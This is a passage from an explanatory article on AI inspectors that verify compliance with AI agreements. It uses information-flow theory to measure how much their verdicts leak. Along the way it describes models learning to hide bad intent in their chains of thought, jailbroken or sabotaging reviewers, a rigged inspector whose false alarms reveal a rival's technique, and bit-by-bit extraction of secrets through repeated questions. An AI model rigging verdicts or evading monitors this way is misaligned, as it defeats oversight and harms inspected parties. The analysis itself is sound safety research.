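# How automated verification systems leak secrets through their verdicts and queries

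## What an automated inspector does and how its answers can leak

Automated verification uses software, increasingly an AI system, to check whether an organisation has followed a rule by reading material that the organisation will not show to outsiders. This may be source code, training data, or logs from the computers on which a developer trains its models. The software reads all of it but releases very little, sometimes a single word such as "compliant". Researchers have proposed such checks for company audits, domestic regulation and treaties on AI, because a developer or a state could then show that it has complied without revealing its secrets. But even a one-word verdict reveals some information, and an outsider who collects many verdicts, or chooses what they cover, may learn much more than whether the rule was followed.

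Every inspection has three parties. The *inspected party* is the developer or state whose secrets could leak. The *asking party* asks questions and receives answers. The *inspector* is the AI system that reads the confidential material and gives an answer, called the *verdict*. Papers in this field mostly call the inspected party the "prover" and the asking party the "verifier". These terms come from computer security and can confuse newcomers, because the "verifier" never sees the evidence.

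*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a working prototype built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Rowstron tried it on the code behind 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private and asking questions such as whether it implements the system described in the paper. The inspected party first sets a limit on the number of questions and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every file, so that it cannot swap a file partway through. The hashes do not prove that the set of files is complete. The inspected party then starts the inspector on hardware that both sides can check, and the asking party connects and sends a question. The inspector is a language model that can list the files, open one, or search across them. It reasons about what it finds, opening more files if needed, and then gives one of four permitted answers: true, false, unsure or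 error. A separate filter blocks anything else. The asking party receives only that one word and may use it to choose its next question. The inspector's full reasoning goes into a log that only the inspected party can decrypt, in case of a later dispute.

The prototype inspector uses an outside company's language model for its harder reasoning, which exposes some of the private material to that company. Rowstron expects better hardware to remove the need for the outside model.

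### Why rivals might accept an AI inspector

A state that limits its own AI development while a rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that states may therefore refuse any limit they cannot check. Yet checking could expose a developer's algorithms, training data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some agreements. Arms control has mostly relied on people looking at sensitive things. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that people remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires.

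Baker and colleagues compare three ways of running the tests. The most predictable is a hard-coded test, software that fixes every step of the analysis in advance. Both sides can read it before it runs and know what it will do. But someone has to foresee the forms a violation might take and write a test general enough to catch them, which Baker and colleagues consider demanding. They still built their detailed proposals around hard-coded tests, in case nothing better is available.

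Human auditors can follow a lead, for example by designing a new test to find out why a log looks odd. But to do so they must see intermediate results, and nobody can wipe their memory afterwards. Companies already face a mild form of this problem in mergers. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "clean teams" read the other firm's confidential files and stay out of decisions in which the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Between hostile states, the precautions would have to be much stricter. Harack and colleagues imagine assessors who work in a sealed facility and send out one yes or no per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that observers can see from outside. Afterwards, the assessors might accept a ban of some years on working for any state or major AI firm, or even spend years living in isolation, though Harack and colleagues concede that isolation looks unworkable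 in most situations.

An AI auditor could design new tests as it goes, as a person does, but its operators could erase what it has read. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested that rivals might jointly build an "evaluations bot" that would do a large amount of work on sensitive data and release only a non-sensitive result. They said its viability would depend on whether it could be competent, trustworthy and robust against adversaries.

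Of these conditions, the outlook has changed most for competence. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found it unclear when AI agents would be capable enough. A year later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) noted that commercial AI code reviewers were in growing use and suggested adapting some of them to look for violations. Scher's main concerns are whether outsiders can confirm that the right review happens every time it should, that nobody can jailbreak the reviewer (trick it into ignoring its instructions), and that the reviewer is not itself trying to sabotage the process. The paper also lists full-time human auditors inside AI companies, modelled on the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

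Parties that use an AI inspector still have to choose how much information it may pass to the asking party. Baker and colleagues describe the same range of options for human auditing, where auditors could receive a single yes or no about compliance, a fixed allowance of intermediate results, or an unlimited quantity of them. A highly capable inspector that writes long reports could reveal far more than a mediocre one that can only answer yes or no.

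### Agreeing on the model, the prompt and the limits

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, give the idea a general form, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. They introduce it with the millionaires' problem, which the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982. Two people want to know which of them is richer, and neither wants to reveal a figure. Cryptographers solve this with a protocol in which the two exchange encrypted messages and end up with the answer. Shumailov and colleagues would have both people give their figures to a language model in a sealed environment, after agreeing on four things:

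- the model, for example Google's open model Gemma;
- the prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
- the input limits: A and B must be 32-bit integers;
- the output limits: the environment releases only "first" or "second".

Parties 1 to *n* hold private data *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and want to compute *y* = *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) for an agreed function *F*. Shumailov and colleagues ask for correctness, meaning that *y* is the output of *F*, and for privacy, meaning that no party learns anything about another's data. Taken literally, the privacy condition is too strong, because the output itself can reveal something about another party's data. If two people compare their wealth, someone with $40 million who hears that the other is richer learns that the other has more than $40 million. The parties can sensibly demand only that nobody learns more than *y*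 and their own data already imply.

The environment must be stateless, keeping nothing from one job to the next, and it must control what goes in and out in a way that the users can verify. The model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues considered all of these conditions only partly achievable when they wrote their paper.

Cryptography is the better tool for comparing two numbers. The reason to use a model is to answer questions that are hard to write down as a formal calculation. In one example, similar to the inspections discussed here, a regulator wants to know whether a business protects its customers' data as promised, and the business wants to keep its other secrets. They agree on a model and a prompt, the model reads the company's code and database setup, and it may output only YES or NO.

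A Trusted Capable Model Environment gains this flexibility by giving up mathematical proof and relying on a judgment that the model will do the job properly. A cryptographic protocol relies instead on mathematical problems that experts believe to be hard. Shumailov and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a task with a clear right answer, which was to check whether a colouring of a network uses three colours without giving two linked points the same one. Its accuracy over a thousand random networks was 35%, but the model is long out of date and the figure is a poor guide to current ones. A side observation from the same test is more relevant today. The model wrote a correct program for the check more often than it carried out the check correctly itself, which suggests that an inspector should hand the well-defined parts of its work to ordinary code.

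### Agreed disclosure, excess leakage and theft

*Leakage* is what the asking party learns about protected information from everything it can observe of an inspection. Some leakage is intended, because the parties agreed to disclose a particular fact, usually whether the inspected party kept the rule. This fact is the *agreed disclosure*, and anything the asking party learns beyond it is *excess leakage*. Theft, in which someone breaks into the system and copies the secrets, is a separate matter.

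Even the agreed disclosure can harm the developer. Scher gives an example of a finding that an AI code reviewer might release: "this code implements a novel training algorithm", which would make it restricted research. A competitor who reads that sentence learns that the developer has a new training algorithm. The developer accepted this disclosure by signing if the agreement calls for findings in this form, but the same sentence is excess leakage if the agreement calls only for "compliant" or "not compliant". A vague agreement therefore makes it hard to say whether anything has leaked.

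A narrow verdict can also reveal a fact it was not meant to reveal. *Auditor in a box* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a demonstration inspector whose output filter can limit each run to a single yes or no. A commenter considered a version in which the inspected developer cannot examine the inspector's model. That model might secretly report that all is well if the developer is not yet using training technique X, and raise a false alarm if it is. The developer could clear its name on appeal, but the party that requested the inspection would already know that it uses technique X, even though every verdict was a permitted answer. The commenter thought this might be acceptable, since only a few bits (yes-or-no answers' worth of information) would leak, and suggested a majority vote among five models from five countries as a remedy.

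Even an honest inspector can leak a secret. Rowstron points out that someone could ask the inspector "Is the first bit of the secret key 1?" and then ask the same about each remaining bit. The inspector's true answers would reveal the whole key.

There are four main routes by which information gets out:

- Answers can leak through their content, through the choice among the permitted words and through sheer number.
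- Questions carry information in the other direction, since the inspected party may work out from them what the asking party knows or suspects.
- Timing and errors can depend on the secret, for instance when the inspector takes longer over some kinds of code or fails on them.
- Records that survive an inspection, such as logs or the inspector's own memory, can come out later.

All four remain open even if nobody breaks in, so from here on we set theft aside and assume that the inspector runs only the code the parties agreed on. The usual way to ensure this is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. The hardware measures the program at launch and signs the measurement, so an outsider can check which code is running.

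This assumption is optimistic about present technology. OpenMined, a privacy non-profit, has run a pilot of confidential evaluation on such hardware with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the tests have so far covered only small, non-production systems, which are weak evidence for the claim about scale. Better hardware would not reduce excess leakage, because even a perfect enclave releases exactly what the agreed code releases. If that code answers a hundred questions about a secret, the enclave releases all hundred answers. The hardware also does not check how the model behaves, so the false alarm over technique X could come from a model that both sides had approved, running in an enclave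 that worked as designed.

### Two developers and a weekly verdict

One example is the monitoring of AI models' reasoning. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a visible text in which they work through a problem before answering or acting. Developers read this text, or have other models read it, for signs of bad intent. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists such monitoring among the company's layers of defence. But training may undermine it. If a model's reward depends on what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.

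Suppose two rival developers, A and B, agree not to train their models on their visible reasoning, so nothing a model writes there may affect its reward. Each might gain from cheating, perhaps because training on the reasoning makes a model look better behaved, and neither will show the other its training code. So once a week an inspector reads the training code, reward settings and logs at each company and sends the other company a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". Each developer is the inspected party in one inspection and the asking party in the other, so each has a reason to want verdicts that reveal a lot about its rival and little about itself. *Auditor in a box* proposes almost the same check, a recurring question about training on the chain of thought, with an output of perhaps one bit a week.

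Under the agreement, the inspector discloses only whether the developer kept the rule that week. Almost everything else it reads is secret information about A that B would like to have, including how A designs its rewards, what data it uses, how large its training runs are, and whether it has started on a new model.

A breach can be accidental. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic mistakenly trained against the chain of thought in around 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. Even a developer acting in good faith may therefore be unable to vouch for itself, which strengthens the case for an inspector. Under the agreement between A and B, however, the inspector would give the same verdict, "not compliant",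 for an accident in 8% of episodes and for a policy covering all of them. B would want to know which it was, and each answer to its further questions would reveal more about how A trains its models.

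## How to measure what a verdict reveals

Before developer A agrees to answer any of B's questions beyond the weekly verdict, it needs a way to compare how much each answer would reveal. The field of quantitative information flow provides measures for this. It started from a stricter ideal, *noninterference*, under which a program's public output must not depend on its secret inputs at all. No useful inspection can meet that standard. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the example of a password checker, which has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection reveals one thing that the password is not. Cryptographers call the information in an agreed output "acceptable leakage" and, according to Ah-Fat and Huth (2019) in *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations*, have largely ignored it.

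We can compare the measures with a small example in which A's training setup combines ten design choices, each either on or off. B thinks all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible configurations are equally likely. They are numbered from 1 to 1,024, and the first half contains every configuration in which the first choice is off. B may ask a truthful inspector one question, and is considering "Is it number 17?" and "Is it in the first half?"

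### The inspector as a channel

The theory treats the inspector as a *channel*, which takes in a secret *s* and puts out an answer *o*. Two sets of numbers describe the situation:

- π(*s*), the *prior*, is the probability that the asking party gives to each possible secret before the inspection.
- *C*(*s*, *o*) is the probability that the inspector gives answer *o* when the secret is *s*. For each secret, these probabilities add up to 1.

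If the inspector always gives the same answer for the same secret, every *C*(*s*, *o*) is 0 or 1, and the answers sort the secrets into groups. The asking party learns only which group contains the secret. "Is it number 17?" splits the secrets into groups of 1 and 1,023, while "Is it in the first half?" splits them into two groups of 512. A realistic question, such as whether the code trains on visible reasoning, also splits the possible codebases into two groups. A language model may answer differently when it reads the same code twice, in which case some values of *C*(*s*, *o*) lie between 0 and 1.

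In the theory, leakage is the asking party's uncertainty about the secret before the verdict minus their uncertainty after it. Measures of leakage differ in how they define uncertainty.

### Shannon leakage

The oldest measure uses the entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948. Here *S* is the unknown secret, *O* is the answer, *p*(*o*) is the overall probability of answer *o*, and *p*(*s*|*o*) is the probability of secret *s* once the asking party has seen *o*. Σₛ is a sum over all secrets, and Σₒ is a sum over all answers.

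*H*(*S*) = Σₛ π(*s*) log₂ (1/π(*s*))

*H*(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ *p*(*o*) Σₛ *p*(*s*|*o*) log₂ (1/*p*(*s*|*o*))

Shannon leakage = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*O*)

*H*(*S*) is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the secret. For 1,024 equally likely configurations, it is 10 bits.

If B asks "Is it number 17?", the answer is "yes" with probability 1/1,024, in which case B's uncertainty drops by the full 10 bits. If the answer is "no", 1,023 configurations remain and the uncertainty drops by only about 0.0014 bits. The average leakage is (1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits. If B asks whether the configuration is in the first half, either answer leaves 512 configurations, so the leakage is exactly 1 bit. By Shannon's measure, the second question leaks about 90 times as much as the first.

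Smith objects that this average, the Shannon leakage, is a poor guide to whether an attacker can guess the secret. He compares two programs that each take a random 128-bit key. The first prints the whole key if the key's last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints "1". The second always prints the key's last 17 bits. The second is slightly worse by Shannon leakage, at 17 bits against about 16.2 for the first. Yet the first reveals the entire key one time in eight, while an attacker who sees the second's output has only a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the key.

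### Min-entropy leakage

Smith proposed to measure the threat directly, as the chance that an attacker who gets one try will guess the secret. He calls this chance the *vulnerability*, *V*. Before the answer, the best guess is the most probable secret. Afterwards the attacker makes the best guess for whichever answer came out:

*V*(*S*) = maxₛ π(*s*)

*V*(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ maxₛ π(*s*) *C*(*s*, *o*)

Min-entropy leakage = log₂ (*V*(*S*|*O*) / *V*(*S*))

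One bit of min-entropy leakage therefore means that the attacker's chance of success has doubled.

Before asking, B has a 1/1,024 chance of guessing the number. Suppose B asks whether it is 17. After a "yes", B is certain to guess correctly, and after a "no", B picks one of the other 1,023. The overall chance is (1/1,024) × 1 + (1,023/1,024) × (1/1,023) = 2/1,024. If B instead asks whether the number is in the first half, it must then choose among 512 numbers, so its chance is again 2/1,024. Both questions double B's chance, so each has a min-entropy leakage of 1 bit. Of Smith's two programs, the one that sometimes prints the key has a min-entropy leakage of about 125 bits and the other 17, so this measure ranks the dangerous program much higher.

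Min-entropy leakage is also an average over the possible answers, not a worst-case measure. A "yes" to "Is it number 17?" reveals all 10 bits, even though the question's Shannon leakage is only 0.011 bits and its min-entropy leakage only 1 bit. A worst-case measure would score each question by its most revealing answer. Smith considers one such measure, from Köpf and Basin, and finds it not very useful, because it gives a password checker the same bad score as a program that prints the password.

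How alarming the worst case should be depends on how likely it is. If B has no prior information, the chance of the revealing "yes" is 1 in 1,024. Suppose instead that B has heard a rumour and thinks there is an even chance that A uses number 17. The chance of a "yes" is then one half. Shannon leakage rises to 1 bit, while min-entropy leakage falls to about 0.0014 bits, because B would have guessed number 17 anyway and the answer hardly improves its chance of being right. B still gains a great deal, because it learns whether to act on the rumour. A developer that faces many low-stakes inspections can reasonably plan by averages, but one that would be ruined by losing a particular secret once also needs to consider the most revealing answer and how likely a well-informed rival is to get it.

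### What a guess is worth to the attacker

Rivals do not always need the exact secret in one try. B might be allowed several guesses, or might care about only one of A's ten design choices. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, work with a more flexible measure, *g-leakage*, which four of them had introduced two years earlier. It adds a *gain function*, *g*(*t*, *s*), which states how much the attacker gains from making guess *t* when the secret is *s*. Gains normally run from 0 for a worthless guess to 1 for an ideal one. The vulnerability becomes the attacker's best expected gain, *G*:

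*G*(*S*) = maxₜ Σₛ π(*s*) *g*(*t*, *s*)

*G*(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ maxₜ Σₛ π(*s*) *C*(*s*, *o*) *g*(*t*, *s*)

g-leakage = log₂ (*G*(*S*|*O*) / *G*(*S*))

If only an exact guess earns anything, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. Other gain functions again give different leakage for B's two questions. With ten guesses allowed, B starts with a chance of 10/1,024. Asking about number 17 raises this only to 11/1,024, while asking about the first half doubles it. If B wants to know only whether the first design choice is on, it starts with a chance of one half. Asking about the first half then gives B the answer, while asking about number 17 barely helps.

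| Measure, in bits | "Is it number 17?" | "Is it in the first half?" |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed by a "yes" | 10 | 1 |
| Revealed by a "no" | 0.0014 | 1 |
| Shannon leakage | 0.011 | 1 |
| Min-entropy leakage | 1 | 1 |
| g-leakage with ten guesses | 0.14 | 1 |
| g-leakage for the first design choice | 0.003 | 1 |

A gain function can also reverse the order in the table, where the question about number 17 looks safer to answer. Suppose that B loses as much from a wrong guess as it gains from a right one, perhaps because it would build a product around the guess, and that B may decline to guess. After the question about the first half, any guess is still wrong 511 times in 512, so B declines and gains nothing. After the question about number 17, B still declines if the answer is "no", but a "yes" lets it guess correctly and gain. Smith makes a similar point about a system in which a wrong guess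 sets off an alert.

In this last case B's expected gain starts at zero, so the ratio in the formula is undefined and the sensible measure is the difference, *G*(*S*|*O*) − *G*(*S*). Alvim and colleagues call this *additive* leakage and the ratio-based kind *multiplicative*, and they show why the additive kind matters even when both are defined. Suppose a database has 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password, and a program reveals one random user's password. An attacker who wants the entire database improves its chance from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. An attacker who wants any one password goes from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. The multiplicative leakage is 10 bits in both cases, but the additive leakage is almost 0 in the first and almost 1 in the second.

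### The most that one verdict can leak

Developer A can compute these figures only if it knows B's prior and gain function, and it will usually know neither. The gains can also change after the inspection. Alvim and colleagues give the example of someone's favourite dish, which looks harmless until medical researchers link that diet to a disease. A therefore needs a limit that holds whatever B knows and wants, which the theory calls a *capacity*.

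There is a simple one. A verdict with *m* possible values leaks at most log₂ *m* bits of min-entropy. The proof takes one line. Every *C*(*s*, *o*) is a probability, so replacing it by 1 can only make the sum larger:

*V*(*S*|*O*) = Σₒ maxₛ π(*s*) *C*(*s*, *o*) ≤ Σₒ maxₛ π(*s*) = *m* × *V*(*S*)

The last step holds because the sum has *m* terms, one for each answer, and each equals *V*(*S*). Dividing by *V*(*S*) and taking the logarithm gives the bound. The proof works for any prior and assumes only that the inspector gives one of *m* answers, so the bound holds whether the inspector is honest, confused or corrupt.

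A verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" can leak at most 1 bit, and both of B's questions leak that much. Rowstron's prototype permits four answers, so each reply can leak up to 2 bits. Smith proved that if the secrets are equally likely, a deterministic program leaks exactly log₂ of the number of outputs it can produce.

A noisy inspector leaks less. If the proof keeps the largest *C*(*s*, *o*) for each answer and does not replace it by 1, the limit becomes the *min-entropy capacity*:

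Capacity = log₂ Σₒ maxₛ *C*(*s*, *o*)

An inspector that answers yes or no correctly 90% of the time has a capacity of log₂ (0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.85 bits. One that tosses a coin has a capacity of log₂ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0 bits, but its verdicts are useless.

The same capacity also limits g-leakage for every prior and every non-negative gain function, a result known as the Miracle Theorem. The proof, almost the same as before, replaces each *C*(*s*, *o*) in the formula for *G*(*S*|*O*) with the largest value it takes for that answer. This can only increase the total, which becomes *G*(*S*) multiplied by the sum inside the capacity. A yes-or-no verdict can therefore at most double B's expected gain under any such gain function. The theorem does not cover the attacker who is penalized for wrong guesses, because that gain function has negative values.

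### Several answers together

If B can ask *K* questions and choose each one based on the answers so far, the limit is *K* × log₂ *m* bits. Once B's rule for choosing questions is fixed, the first question has at most *m* answers. Each answer determines the second question, which also has at most *m* answers, and so on, so there are at most *m*ᴷ possible sequences of answers. The questions reveal nothing more about the secret, because anyone who knows the rule can work them out from the answers. The whole sequence therefore acts as a single verdict with at most *m*ᴷ possible values, which gives a limit of log₂ *m*ᴷ, or *K* × log₂ *m*.

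Picking some questions at random does not help B. As Mestel (2019) points out in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, B might as well make all its random choices before the session and then follow the fixed strategy they select. Mestel also shows that for deterministic systems the limit is exact if one counts only the sequences that can occur under B's best strategy. This count can be the starting point for a query budget, which caps the number of answers.

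How close a real interrogation comes to the limit depends on the questions. If B asks about one configuration at a time, ten answers raise its chance of guessing correctly to 11/1,024, a leakage of about 3.5 bits. If B halves the remaining list each time, ten answers identify the configuration and leak all 10 bits. In general, *k* one-at-a-time questions sort the secrets into at most *k* + 1 groups, while *k* halving questions can sort them into 2ᵏ. Smith found this troubling, because each question on its own leaks 1 bit in either case. Mestel found a similar split among deterministic systems with a finite number of internal states. The amount an observer can learn from them grows either linearly or only logarithmically with the length of the interaction, and a fast algorithm can determine which. He regards the logarithmic systems as safe and the others as dangerous.

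Stopping B from adapting its questions would not help much here. B could write down ten questions in advance, one for each design choice, and learn exactly as much as by halving. *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, by Boreale and Pampaloni, proves a general version of this for inspectors that keep no memory between answers. A questioner who fixes the list beforehand can learn as much as one who adapts, but may need a list that is longer by a factor of at most the number of different questions available. With no limit on length, both learn the same amount, and they miss only the differences between secrets that no permitted question can detect. The choice of permitted questions therefore matters more than the order in which B asks them.

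Measuring the min-entropy leakage of each question separately and adding up the results can underestimate the total. Alvim and colleagues describe a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, in a population where 1 person in 125 has it. One test leaks zero bits of min-entropy, because "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result. But if someone takes the test twice and the errors are independent, two positive results make "cancer" the better guess, so the pair leaks slightly more than zero. Similarly, a series of verdicts from an inspector that sometimes raises false alarms could leak information even if each verdict seems to reveal nothing on its own.

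Adding the capacities of separate tests gives an upper limit on what they leak together. Each test has a capacity of log₂ (0.90 + 0.93), about 0.87 bits, so two tests can leak at most twice that. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, derive such bounds for systems made of many parts, assuming that for a given secret the outcome of one part does not influence another. An inspector that remembers its earlier answers breaks this assumption. The cruder limit of *K* × log₂ *m* still holds in that case, because it only counts the possible sequences of answers.

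### Where the limit misleads

The count *m* has to include everything that B can observe. Suppose the inspector returns "compliant" or "not compliant" after a varying delay, and B can tell 16 different delays apart. B then sees one of 32 possible outcomes, so the limit is 5 bits, not the 1 bit that counting only the two verdicts would give. An error message or a refusal to answer also counts as an outcome.

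The limit also doesn't measure how much each bit helps B. One bit doubles B's chance of a correct guess, which matters little if the chance rises from 1/1,024 to 1/512 but a great deal if it rises from 1/2 to 1. So a small leak is most dangerous for secrets that B has nearly worked out or that have few possible values, such as whether A uses a certain technique.

The limit also does not separate the agreed disclosure from excess leakage. Shannon's measure can be split into the two. If *F* is the fact that the parties agreed to disclose, the total leakage is the leakage about *F* plus the excess, which is whatever the verdict reveals about the rest of the secret to someone who already knows *F*. A verdict that depends only on whether A kept the rule has zero excess. In the false-alarm scheme from the previous section, a rigged inspector accuses a compliant developer only if the developer uses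 technique X. If B already knows that A is compliant and thinks X is as likely as not, the verdict leaks 1 bit, all of it excess, even though the possible verdicts and the limit are the same as in an honest inspection. Smith left extending min-entropy leakage to permitted disclosures for later work.

Secrets can also be correlated, so that an answer about one reveals something about another. Alvim and colleagues retell an example from Cynthia Dwork. Someone who knows how Alan Turing's height compares with that of the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from a database about Lithuanian women that does not mention him. Alvim and colleagues prove that the leakage about the second secret never exceeds the capacity of the channel, whatever the correlation, so the limit holds even though nobody can list all the correlations an attacker knows. Mestel later sharpened this bound to an exact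 formula for the maximum leakage about any correlated secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach*, start from the attacker's side and define *maximal leakage* as the largest factor by which an answer can increase the attacker's chance of correctly guessing any function of the secret, including randomized functions.

These results limit what an answer reveals about each secret, but they do not limit how many secrets one answer can affect. Suppose a single design choice determines which chips A has to order, how much its next training run will cost and when it can release the resulting model. A one-bit answer about the design can then double B's chance of guessing each of the three. If A had given each secret its own allowance of one bit, a single answer could use up all three allowances. A similar problem arises from week to week, because A's code this week is mostly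 last week's code, so B can combine the two verdicts as evidence about much the same secret.

### Leakage from a language model

For the example with 1,024 configurations, anyone can write out the full table of *C*(*s*, *o*) and compute every measure exactly. This becomes impractical for programs far smaller than a language model. Ah-Fat and Huth note that the general method for computing the leakage of a joint calculation takes time proportional to the square of the product of the input sizes. If the target and one other participant each hold a number with a million possible values, that is about 10²⁴ steps. Ah-Fat and Huth found a fast formula, but only for simple weighted sums of three parties' inputs.

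Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the obstacle in general. In *Quantitative Information Flow*, Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010) proved that deciding which of two programs leaks more is #P-hard, even when the programs have no loops and use only true-or-false variables. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. Their *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) gives a similar hardness result for checking whether one such program leaks less than a given number of bits. An inspector's input is an entire codebase with its logs, and nobody can list the possible codebases, let alone say how probable B considers each one.

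Kawamoto and colleagues note that when a large system's inner workings are unknown, analysts can estimate the leakage of individual parts from trial runs, but not the leakage of the whole. To estimate an inspector's leakage, A could prepare two versions of its code that both keep the rule and differ only in whether they use technique X, then run the inspector many times on each. Suppose it wrongly returns "not compliant" in 2% of runs on one version and 10% on the other. The capacity for this one secret is then log₂(0.98 + 0.10), or about 0.11 bits per verdict. This small leak adds up over repeated verdicts. If the errors are independent from week to week, B can expect about one false alarm a year from the first version and five from the second. By counting a year's false alarms, B could tell the two versions apart about nine times in ten.

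*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) reports estimates of this kind for attacks on language models. In experiments on seven widely used models, it found that the number of queries an attack needed was inversely proportional to the bits each answer leaked.

Such tests find leakage only about the secrets that the tester thought of varying, and they miss rare behaviour. If an inspector never misbehaves in 3,000 runs, the tester can be about 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs on similar code. If someone has trained the model to change its verdict when its input contains a particular string, random trials will almost never include that string. The limit of log₂ *m* bits per answer still applies to such a model, as long as ordinary code outside it blocks everything except the *m* permitted answers and hides any differences in timing.

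## Which AI development secrets a few bits can give away

Developer A can cap the number of bits that each inspection releases, but it still needs to know how much harm those bits could do. That depends on how long the secret is and on whether a small part of it is useful by itself. Eighty bits of A's model weights would be useless to B, but a single bit about A's research plans might change what B works on next year.

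Suppose the agreement lets the inspector release 80 bits per session, a figure whose origin we explain later, under query budgets. Five kinds of secret then fare very differently:

| Secret | Length in bits | What B gains from 1 bit | What B gains from 80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion | Nothing useful | Nothing useful |
| A new algorithm, as 2 kilobytes of code | 16,000 | Almost nothing | One part in 200 |
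| A random 128-bit key | 128 | Half as many keys to try | A search of a few days |
| Which of 1,024 known techniques A uses | 10 | Half the list | The technique |
| Whether A's next large training run has begun | 1 | The answer | The answer |

### Weights, keys and lists of techniques

A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each make 8 trillion bits, so B would need 100 billion sessions to collect them all. At one session per second, that would take more than 3,000 years. Compressing the weights would shorten this somewhat, but not enough to matter. A single session yields only ten parameters, too few to run a model. Attackers can also imitate a model by studying its ordinary answers, a different threat that we discuss later.

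Each bit of a cryptographic key that B learns halves the number of keys it has to test. If B learns 80 bits of a 128-bit key, about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) possibilities remain, and a computer that tests a billion keys per second could try them all in a little over three days. But keys are the easiest of these secrets to protect, partly because A can replace them, unlike its research results. A can use 256-bit keys, which would leave B with 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities, far too many to test, or it can keep its keys out of the inspected files and replace them after each inspection.

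B can find A's technique with ten yes-or-no answers, as it found A's configuration earlier, only if it already has a list of 1,024 candidates that includes the technique. If A has invented something that B has never heard of, B will learn only that none of its guesses is right. B would then have to extract a description of the method, and two kilobytes of code would take 200 sessions, or almost four years of weekly inspections. B's experts could probably fill in much of the code themselves, so B may need considerably fewer sessions.

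A secret's length alone is a poor guide to whether a few bits can give it away. A's code repository is enormous, but it may contain a line that sets the size of the next training run, and B could learn that number without learning the rest.

### Facts that fit in one answer

Some of A's most valuable secrets are answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether A uses technique X, whether its large run has begun, or whether a certain approach works at scale.

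The last of these can be very expensive for B to find out alone. Davidson explains why in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). Many improvements to training algorithms help little or even do some harm in small training runs, and their benefit grows with the amount of computation. Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵.

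A developer that tried the idea only at the smaller scale would see a 10% gain and might drop it. To observe the fourfold gain directly, it would need 100,000 times as much computation. In practice, developers rarely need a run that large because they test at several sizes and extrapolate, but extrapolation can mislead them. If A has done the large run, one bit is enough to pass on the result.

### What one bit is worth to a rival

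We can use invented numbers to show how much such a bit could be worth. B has enough money to pursue one of two research directions, X or Y, only one of which will work at scale. B thinks there is a 60% chance that it is X. The right direction would earn B $100 million, and the wrong one would earn nothing. Both cost the same, so we leave the cost out.

Without any leak, B chooses X and expects to earn 0.6 × $100 million = $60 million. If A has already tried both and a verdict reveals which one worked, B will choose correctly and earn $100 million, so the bit is worth $40 million to B. In the terms used earlier, B's earnings are a gain function and the $40 million is the additive leakage. The multiplicative leakage is only log₂(100/60) ≈ 0.74 bits, which would look harmless in a report.

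More often, B would learn only which direction A is pursuing, and A might be wrong. Suppose A picks the right direction 90% of the time, whichever one it is. If B copies A, it expects to earn $90 million, so the bit is worth $30 million. In general, let *p* be B's confidence in its favourite direction (at least one half) and *q* the chance that A's choice is right:

Value of the bit = (*q* − *p*) × $100 million if *q* > *p*, and zero otherwise

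| B's confidence in X beforehand | Value if A is always right | Value if A is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $50 million | $40 million |
| 60% | $40 million | $30 million |
| 95% | $5 million | $0 |

In the bottom right corner, B would stay with X whatever it heard about A, so the bit has no value for that decision. The bit is most useful to a rival that has narrowed its options to two and cannot choose between them, but A usually has no way of knowing how undecided B is.

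### Thirteen numbers from OpenAI

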